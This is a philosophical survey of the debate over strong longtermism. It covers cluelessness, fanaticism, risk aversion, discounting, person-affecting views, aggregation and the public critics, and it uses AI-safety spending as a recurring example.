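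- We always reason with a coarse picture of the world. Lacking a relevant distinction is like lacking any other piece of information, and doesn't make it irrational to act on what we have.
- We can add a "catch-all" possibility to the calculation, covering everything that hasn't occurred to us.
- There may be better options that we haven't thought of, but the argument needs only a lower limit on how much good the best option does.

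DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers the version of this passage in the 2025 chapter. DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. We have no such reason if our understanding of the total consequences is too coarse, and DiGiovanni thinks it always is. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism never gives us a reason to choose one action over another, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, still can.

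On this account, unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty because someone who is uncertain can specify the outcomes they are weighing. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of enormously different value, many of which we cannot describe. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, therefore replaces expected value with a version that accounts for unawareness. It considers every plausible way of assigning precise values to such coarse outcomes, and ranks one strategy above another only if the first does better under all of them.

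The catch-all has the same difficulty, because someone has to give it a value. Setting it to zero assumes that unknown benefits and harms balance exactly. DiGiovanni objects that any new discovery would probably change our view of what else we are missing, so the two would no longer balance. Appealing to a lower limit doesn't help either, because an option's unknown effects are part of its value. If we cannot value them, we don't know whether the option reaches the limit.

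Greaves and MacAskill show in their replies that we can have expected values despite unawareness, but not that the ones they use are well supported. They add that their figures are reasonable after taking unawareness into account, which is the claim in dispute.

DiGiovanni's conclusion is also open to doubt, partly because it is so sweeping. We are unaware of many things in everyday life and still make sensible choices. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday choices we understand the relevant mechanisms or have a record of success in similar cases, whereas altruists keep discovering considerations that make a seemingly good project look bad. How much this history proves depends on the project. Astronomers understand orbits very well, so a survey is unlikely to make an asteroid impact more probable. The remaining doubt is whether humanity's survival is good for the universe as a whole. With AI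 policy, we can also doubt whether the work achieves its immediate aim.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) counted 76 entries. Thornley won with an essay on third actions and mixed actions. A mixed action leaves the choice to chance, such as a coin toss, and can rule out options that the maximality rule would otherwise permit. Suppose action A is worth 10 on one probability function and 0 on another, action B is worth 0 and 10, and action C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both functions, but tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 on both, so C is ruled out, though the choice between A and B remains unsettled. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

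If the argument does succeed, it doesn't by itself favor near-term charity, because the total effects of bednets are unclear too. It would do so only if we may set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks that anyone who accepts this kind of "bracketing" should arguably put near-term causes first, contrary to strong longtermism.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

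Now suppose we know the probabilities. You can save a thousand lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill grant that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, which is why fanaticism worries them.

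Greaves and MacAskill keep expected value because the alternatives also look bad. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas construct a sequence of gambles. The first saves a thousand lives for certain. The second has a 99% chance of saving ten times as many, which seems better. Each later gamble multiplies the previous probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After about 2,750 steps, the probability is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), the last gamble is better than saving a thousand people for certain.

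Anyone who rejects this conclusion but keeps transitivity must be "timid" at some step, holding that no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases. It can also make a choice depend on how things are going in remote places the choice doesn't affect.

However, the sequence supports only the claim that some benefit is large enough, and the number of lives at its end has more than 2,700 digits. If the sequence instead rose from a thousand lives to a quintillion in the same number of steps, each step would offer about 1.3% more lives for a 1% lower probability, and it is much less obvious that one must accept every such trade. Someone could therefore accept fanaticism in principle and still save the thousand in Greaves and MacAskill's example.

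Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) adds an argument about background uncertainty. We don't know how much good the world contains, partly because we know little about things like the lives of people in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, a gamble with a tiny chance of a huge benefit can be more likely than the safe option to bring the total to at least any given level. Refusing the gamble is then very hard to justify. But suppose historians could tell you the exact value of those ancient lives. Someone who rejects fanaticism would then go back to the safe option whatever the value was, unless their choice depends on ancient history. They would therefore have to make a choice now that they know they would reject if they learned more.

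There are several ways to avoid fanaticism, and each has a cost:

- *A ceiling on value.* If the value of an outcome can approach a limit but never pass it, no prize is large enough to justify every long shot. But saving a life is then worth less if the universe already contains a lot of good, so the decision may depend on distant galaxies.
- *Ignoring small probabilities.* One can treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the 18th century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, while the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Besides the choice of threshold, the problem is that one can divide any event into possibilities so specific that each falls below it.
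- *Requiring only stochastic dominance.* Tarsney has proposed that we must choose one option over another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Given realistic background uncertainty, this often agrees with expected value at moderate odds and leaves extreme long shots optional. The result depends on how wide the background uncertainty is, and if it is wide enough, Wilkinson's argument returns.

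Tarsney's proposal seems the most promising of these because it explains why ordinary risks deserve our attention without requiring us to take every long shot.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the charge of fanaticism to apply. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times the risk of dying on one of those trips.

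An individual donor faces much longer odds. If a gift's effect is proportional to its size, $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe. (The 2021 text has "$10 billion" here, but the result follows only from the $1 billion used earlier.) Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday precautions involve odds like these. They are inclined to distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities and rely instead on our intuitions about society's choice. This has some merit, because if every donor ignored their own contribution, a project worth funding as a whole would get no money.

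The reply works much better for AI than for Greaves and MacAskill's other examples. On their figures, spending $250 billion to guard against pandemics lowers extinction risk by about 1 in 2.2 million, and finding the remaining large asteroids lowers it by 1 in 300 billion. A society that funds the asteroid survey is therefore less likely to prevent extinction than one person who gives $10,000 to AI safety. Even the AI figure is below Buffon's threshold.

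Estimates of the future's size can also depend on a tiny credence that humanity will settle the galaxy. Someone who ignores such credences is left with something closer to the restricted estimate, on which only the AI work still beats bednets. A longtermist who rejects fanaticism therefore has to rely heavily on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending.

### Ambiguity and risk

Many people also dislike unknown probabilities. They would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, seems to favour bednets, whose near-term effects researchers have measured.

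Greaves and MacAskill consider ambiguity aversion irrational, but they also argue that it wouldn't defeat their case. An altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in their own contribution to it, and a contribution that is ambiguous on its own can make the overall outcome less ambiguous. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. A second $100 bet, on black from the same urn, is ambiguous on its own, but together the two bets guarantee you $100. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, with published estimates from about 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason why preparing for pandemics would make it more ambiguous.

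Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad outcomes, even when the probabilities are known. Greaves and MacAskill think it strengthens the case for longtermism, because longtermist projects reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that it may weaken the case instead. Humanity might survive into a long future of misery, which would be worse than extinction. Preventing extinction makes that future more likely, along with better ones, and a risk-averse altruist gives the miserable one extra weight.

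Pettigrew uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. One starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%.

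Suppose that a terrible future is worth −100 and a wonderful one +100, while extinction and unremarkable futures are worth 0. There is a 4% chance of the terrible future and a 16% chance of the wonderful one. The risk-weighted value is then

−100 + (0.96)² × 100 + (0.16)² × 100 = −5.28.

Now suppose that work against extinction makes both long futures a quarter more likely.

| Option | Terrible future | Wonderful future | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
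|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4% | 16% | 12 | −5.28 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 5% | 20% | 15 | −5.75 |
| Ensure extinction | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

By the risk-weighted measure, reducing extinction risk makes things worse and ensuring extinction is the best option, even though the wonderful future is four times as likely as the terrible one. Greaves and MacAskill mention Buchak's theory only to say that its differences from the standard account of risk aversion don't matter for their purposes. Those differences don't matter much for Pettigrew's argument either, because the standard account gives the same ranking if the terrible future counts as more than four times as bad as the wonderful one is good.

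Pettigrew doesn't endorse extinction and leaves open what we should conclude. Many people will take the result as a reason to reject the assumptions behind it, such as total utilitarianism or the idea that only consequences matter. A longtermist can also question the degree of risk aversion. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, reducing extinction risk raises the value from 0.5 to 1.5 and is again the best option in the table. The result also depends on the odds of a terrible future, which nobody knows.

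Another reply is to change projects. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to a neutral one is worth 1.93, nearly twice its expected value of 1, while moving a point from a neutral future to the wonderful one is worth only 0.33. A risk-averse longtermist therefore has strong reason to work against permanent tyranny or the mass suffering of digital minds, and much less reason to look for asteroids. Risk aversion also strengthens the case for AI work that aims to prevent a future worse than extinction, but Pettigrew's objection also applies to work that aims to stop AI from killing everyone.

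## Whose lives count, what is owed to them, and the public criticism

The calculations so far give a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as close to essential, conceding that the argument would fail with even a modest pure time preference.

### Discounting the future

Pure time preference, the disputed part of the discount rate, means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Economists write it as δ (delta). Another reason they discount future benefits is that an extra dollar does less for people who are already richer.

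The table, which is not from the paper, shows how much this matters. It applies Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures to everyone who lives after the first 100 years. It assumes that ten billion people live in each century, as in the restricted estimate, and that welfare loses a fixed percentage of its weight every year.

| Yearly discount | Weight of these lives, in present lives | Lives per $100 of AI work |
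|---|---|---|
| None | 100 trillion | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1 trillion | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90 billion | 0.09 |
| 1% | 4 billion | 0.004 |

Bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100, so if future lives are discounted at 1% a year, nets do about six times as much good as the AI work. A larger future doesn't change this, because at that rate a life 10,000 years away has less than 10⁻⁴³ of the weight of a present one, and even 10²⁴ such lives would together count for far less than one person today. At a rate of 0.01%, however, the AI work does 40 times as much good as nets.

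The usual case for a zero rate is that a date seems to have no moral importance in itself. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, asks us to imagine that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would still have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. They also cite a survey of economists in which 38% of specialists in discounting favoured a zero rate.

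Partiality offers a better argument for discounting than time does. Most of us think it is acceptable to care more about our relatives than about strangers. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers whether this also applies between generations, since people alive now are, as a group, more closely related to the next few generations than to distant ones. Mogensen finds several limitations in this argument but thinks they largely disappear for decisions that concern the global community, such as climate policy.

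Riedener replies that kinship cannot justify enough discounting. Your descendants will all be at least as closely related to you as a stranger is today, and we owe strangers a good deal. The discount therefore has a limit, unlike a yearly rate that compounds forever. On the restricted estimate, if people in the far future counted for a hundredth as much as our contemporaries, $100 of AI work would still do as much good as saving one life. Their weight would have to fall below 1 in 4,000 before spending the money on bed nets did more good.

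Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, offer other reasons to care less about people further in the future, including equality and special duties. These reasons would defeat the argument only if they also produced a discount that keeps compounding or one that levels off at a very low weight.

### Extinction and the people who never live

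Most of the paper's examples also assume that it is good if more happy people exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not be worse for people who never came to exist. Greaves and MacAskill accept that on such views the loss of future generations is at worst neutral, so the asteroid and pandemic projects lose most of their far-future value.

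Many people who find this attractive also accept an asymmetry between good and bad lives. They think we have no reason to create a person just because that person would be happy, but we do have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable. Humanity's survival can then look worse than neutral. If one in a thousand of the 10¹⁴ people in the restricted estimate had a life that would be better not lived, survival would bring 100 billion miserable lives, and the happy lives would not offset them. Some milder versions let good lives offset bad ones but give them no value beyond that.

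Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of AI. The future population may be enormous whether or not a superintelligent system, or a dictator using one, takes permanent control, and our actions affect how well those people live. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to improve the lives of a population of roughly fixed size. This reply also works if the future is bad on the whole, because we could still make it less bad.

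It works less well on the restricted estimate, which assumes no digital minds. The population surviving an AI takeover would consist mostly of such minds, so without them the main remaining case is a human population under a permanent dictatorship. If one in a hundred of the catastrophes averted were such dictatorships, the estimate would fall from 100 lives per $100 to about 1. That is still 40 times the figure for nets, but only if the spending is as good at preventing permanent dictatorship as at preventing other AI catastrophes.

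The non-identity problem is a further difficulty. A world under a dictator would contain different people from a free one, because different couples would meet and have children at different times. If the dictator's subjects had lives worth living, the dictatorship wouldn't have made them worse off, since they wouldn't otherwise have existed. On "narrow" person-affecting views, we cannot compare the two worlds, which Greaves and MacAskill consider reason enough to reject those views. On "wide" views, we match each person in one world with somebody in the other and compare their welfare, even if they are different people. The AI reply works only on a wide view, or if the future would be so bad that the asymmetry counts against it.

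Some people stop short of a person-affecting view and hold only that adding good lives is neutral. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, a talk at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argues that this doesn't protect present people from the claims of future people. If adding good lives makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, then a serious loss for present people, combined with enough added lives, can produce a result that isn't worse overall. John Broome calls this "greedy" neutrality, because the neutral addition swallows up the loss. Steele, who also wrote the chapter on neutrality in *Essays on Longtermism*, concludes that the best way to resist longtermist demands is to dispute the empirical claims behind them.

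Greedy neutrality implies that sacrificing present welfare for a larger future may be no worse than buying nets. This doesn't establish ASL, which requires the long-term option to be much better.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

Deontic strong longtermism (DSL) holds that in the most important decisions we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. This goes further than the claim that the far future determines which options are best, which might still leave us free to choose others.

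Greaves and MacAskill's argument for DSL uses two ideas from moral theories that reject utilitarianism. A side-constraint is a limit on what we may do to people even for the sake of a better outcome, such as a ban on torture. A personal prerogative is a permission to give our own lives, projects and families more weight than an impartial observer would. The argument runs:

1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and any personal prerogatives are minor by comparison, we ought to choose a near-best option.
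2. The most important decisions facing us today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, we ought to choose a near-best option.

Together with ASL, this implies DSL.

The first premise is more modest than it may look, because it allows that some acts are always wrong and others, such as saving your own child, are always permissible. In its support, Greaves and MacAskill point out that few people agree with Kant that lying is wrong even to save a friend's life. They add that in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives.

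The second premise fits some decisions better than others. If you have already decided to give away $10,000, sending it to one charity instead of another requires little sacrifice from you and violates nobody's rights. Choosing a career is similar, though it may involve more sacrifice. It is less clear how much a person should give in total, or how much of its income a society should spend on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill don't try to settle this, but they argue that even if there is a limit to what morality can require, our societies and most people in rich countries are far below it.

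Greaves and MacAskill also claim less for the second premise than for ASL. They defend ASL even on the restricted estimate, but say the stakes are high enough for DSL "at least" on the two larger estimates. Someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth could therefore accept their claim about value and still doubt their claim about duty.

### Do we owe anything to people our choices create?

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill relied on the broader principle that constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* criticizes that principle with an example that is also relevant to the newer version.

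Mogensen discusses a hypothetical woman, Hiroko, who has an infection that will clear within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, which Mogensen assumes would make its life go less well. If she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. Most people think she ought to wait. Mogensen suggests that waiting would be better but isn't obligatory. He reasons that Hiroko is permitted to have a blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one, so it would be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. He admits that permissions don't always combine in this way, but finds no good explanation of why they wouldn't here.

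If Hiroko may make this choice once, she may presumably make it repeatedly, so the total difference in welfare can be as large as we like. High stakes would therefore not make a permissible choice wrong. Efforts to improve the far future also change who will live in it, so they might be admirable but not required.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would undermine the case for climate policy. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who aren't yet born, and any serious policy will change who those people are. It seems clear that governments ought to act anyway.

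That is a serious drawback of Mogensen's view, but there may be other grounds for climate policy. Perhaps emitters violate the rights of future people even if those people wouldn't have existed without the emissions. A longtermist could make the same argument against companies that build dangerous AI, but not against a failure to look for asteroids. Hiroko's decision is also unusually private, and we may allow her a freedom that we would deny to a government.

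### Many small claims against a few large ones

Another objection is that, even if future people have claims on us, we may not add those claims together. In T. M. Scanlon's standard example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should interrupt the match, however many viewers that annoys.

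Mogensen accepts that with enough viewers, leaving Jones to suffer would produce the better outcome. But if we ought to rescue him anyway, high stakes don't always determine what we should do. The example involves no serious side-constraint and requires no great sacrifice from the rescuer, so it also counts against the narrower 2021 premise.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) applies this to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. If we compare claims one person at a time, each patient has a far stronger claim to Arthur's help than anyone the research would protect.

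Some philosophers allow claims to add up if each is serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. On this view, saving ten people from paralysis might take priority over saving one from death. Curran argues that tiny risks are not serious enough to be weighed against a near-certain death. For example, it would be wrong to let a child choke in order to avoid the very small risk of being killed while crossing the road to help.

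Curran concludes that Arthur should treat the patients whether we consider each person's prospects or who will actually die. On the second approach, an AI catastrophe would kill all of the 100 million people or none, so the research will almost certainly save nobody, whereas Arthur could expect it to save about 50 of them if they faced separate risks. Karri Heikkinen has also argued that strong longtermism conflicts with views on which small claims cannot be added up.

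Greaves and MacAskill answer with their own examples. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or reduce their carbon footprint. Yet people sometimes have a duty to do these things, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. In a footnote, they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

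A bednet slightly lowers the risk of death for whoever sleeps under it, and nobody can identify the child who would otherwise have died. But each person's risk is largely independent of the others', so a large programme will almost certainly save lives. The people who would receive nets therefore have a strong claim to help if we judge by outcomes, but a weaker claim than Arthur's patients if we judge by each person's prospects.

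Refusing to add up small claims also has an awkward consequence for present policy. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but if small claims can't be added up, it seems the money must go to one patient who will otherwise die. Curran replies by assessing whole programmes. A country that prepares for many disasters can expect to save somebody eventually, whereas attempts to influence the distant future are so unlikely to work that no feasible number of them would make success likely.

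For AI, the strength of the objection depends on how high the risk is and how much we can reduce it. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1%, eliminating the risk would improve each person's chance of avoiding catastrophe by only one in a thousand. If the risk is 5%, a programme that halved it would improve that chance by 2.5 percentage points, which would give everyone, including people alive today, a substantial claim. The objection is therefore much stronger against a small donation than against a large government programme aimed at a serious risk.

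### How far beneficence reaches

In another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Charlotte Unruh questions whether we have any general duty to produce the best outcome. Unruh argues that we must help others often enough, but have some freedom to choose whom to help and how. On this view, we can meet the duty by giving to benefit the far future or by giving to people in need today.

This freedom is hard to defend when helping requires no sacrifice. If your finger were on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger, you could hardly refuse to press it because you prefer to support music. If a second button would support music instead, perhaps you could choose that one, but not if the first would prevent a genocide. A defender of DSL can add that a good person wants to know which option is most worth choosing, not just which ones are permissible. That is a reasonable aim,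 but it weakens DSL to the claim that someone who helps the poor today makes a worse choice without failing in a duty.

Riedener argues that we have reason to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today, because helping them would be less authentic and would add less meaning to our lives. The argument assumes that a good life consists partly of things like friendship and achievement, whether or not they bring pleasure. In a million years, people may value things we cannot imagine, such as performances with moving magnets for an audience that can sense magnetic fields. Promoting such goods would be like teaching Zen without understanding or enjoying it. We would also have little influence over what made those lives good. Riedener compares us to a sperm donor, whose life gains less meaning from the child's good life than does the life of the mother who raises the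 child.

These may be real reasons, but they would have to be very strong to outweigh the numbers in the paper. They also apply less to preventing terrible futures, since we understand misery and oppression better than unfamiliar kinds of happiness. Riedener acknowledges that if pleasure is all that makes a life good, we can care about it authentically at any distance.

### The public critics

Outside academic philosophy, the best-known critic is Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism. In essays published in 2021, Torres argued that longtermism makes present suffering look trivial beside an imagined future and could be used to justify terrible acts. One of Torres's examples is Beckstead's suggestion, in his dissertation, that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because of its wider economic effects.

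Greaves and MacAskill don't make that claim, and they give every life equal weight. But if long-run effects matter most, the value of saving someone will depend mainly on what follows from it, and ASL doesn't rule out that this favours saving the rich. On their figures, funding AI research is also at least thousands of times better than buying bednets for people who need them today. The charge that this devalues those people is fair as a description of where the money would go, but not if it means that their lives count for less.

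Critics also charge that strong longtermism could justify atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the long-term benefits of the French Revolution could justify the guillotine. They argue that prohibitions on such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, just as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

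The paper doesn't recommend atrocities, and its argument for DSL applies only where there are no serious side-constraints. But this rules out atrocities only for readers who already accept moral rules against them. A strict utilitarian, who recognises no side-constraints, can rely only on the claim that a better alternative will usually exist.

MacAskill's more recent work doesn't resolve this problem. MacAskill and Assadi reject their imagined authoritarian world government because it would make the future 5% less valuable. If the loss were only 0.5%, the same calculation would favour it. A side-constraint could still rule it out, but their calculation doesn't include one.

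*Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Torres misrepresents longtermist positions and overlooks how much longtermists disagree, but sometimes raises important issues. *A Harmful Idea*, a rejoinder, blames effective altruism's wealth and dislike of criticism for making honest debate almost impossible. The movement's funding may well discourage some critics, but the academic record is more open than this implies. Greaves and her co-editors published Curran, Unruh and Riedener in the same volume as the paper they criticise.

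The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has focused on who benefits from longtermism. In a 2024 article, Gebru and Torres placed it among a group of ideologies that they trace to eugenics and believe are driving the race to build highly capable AI. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both serve wealthy technologists and distract from the harm AI companies already do. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, an essay on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, likewise describes a small, well-funded and "stealthily influential" movement.

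The movement's history gives these critics some support. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major longtermist donor until the company collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. MacAskill had advised his foundation. Greaves and MacAskill list safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the groups doing useful work, so companies building advanced AI could benefit from their recommendations. But they also treat the use of superintelligence to entrench one ruler's power as a catastrophe, and they don't call for anyone to build such systems faster. Bankman-Fried's crimes and the interests of AI companies are good reasons to examine who makes the estimates and who receives the money, but they don't show whether $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes.
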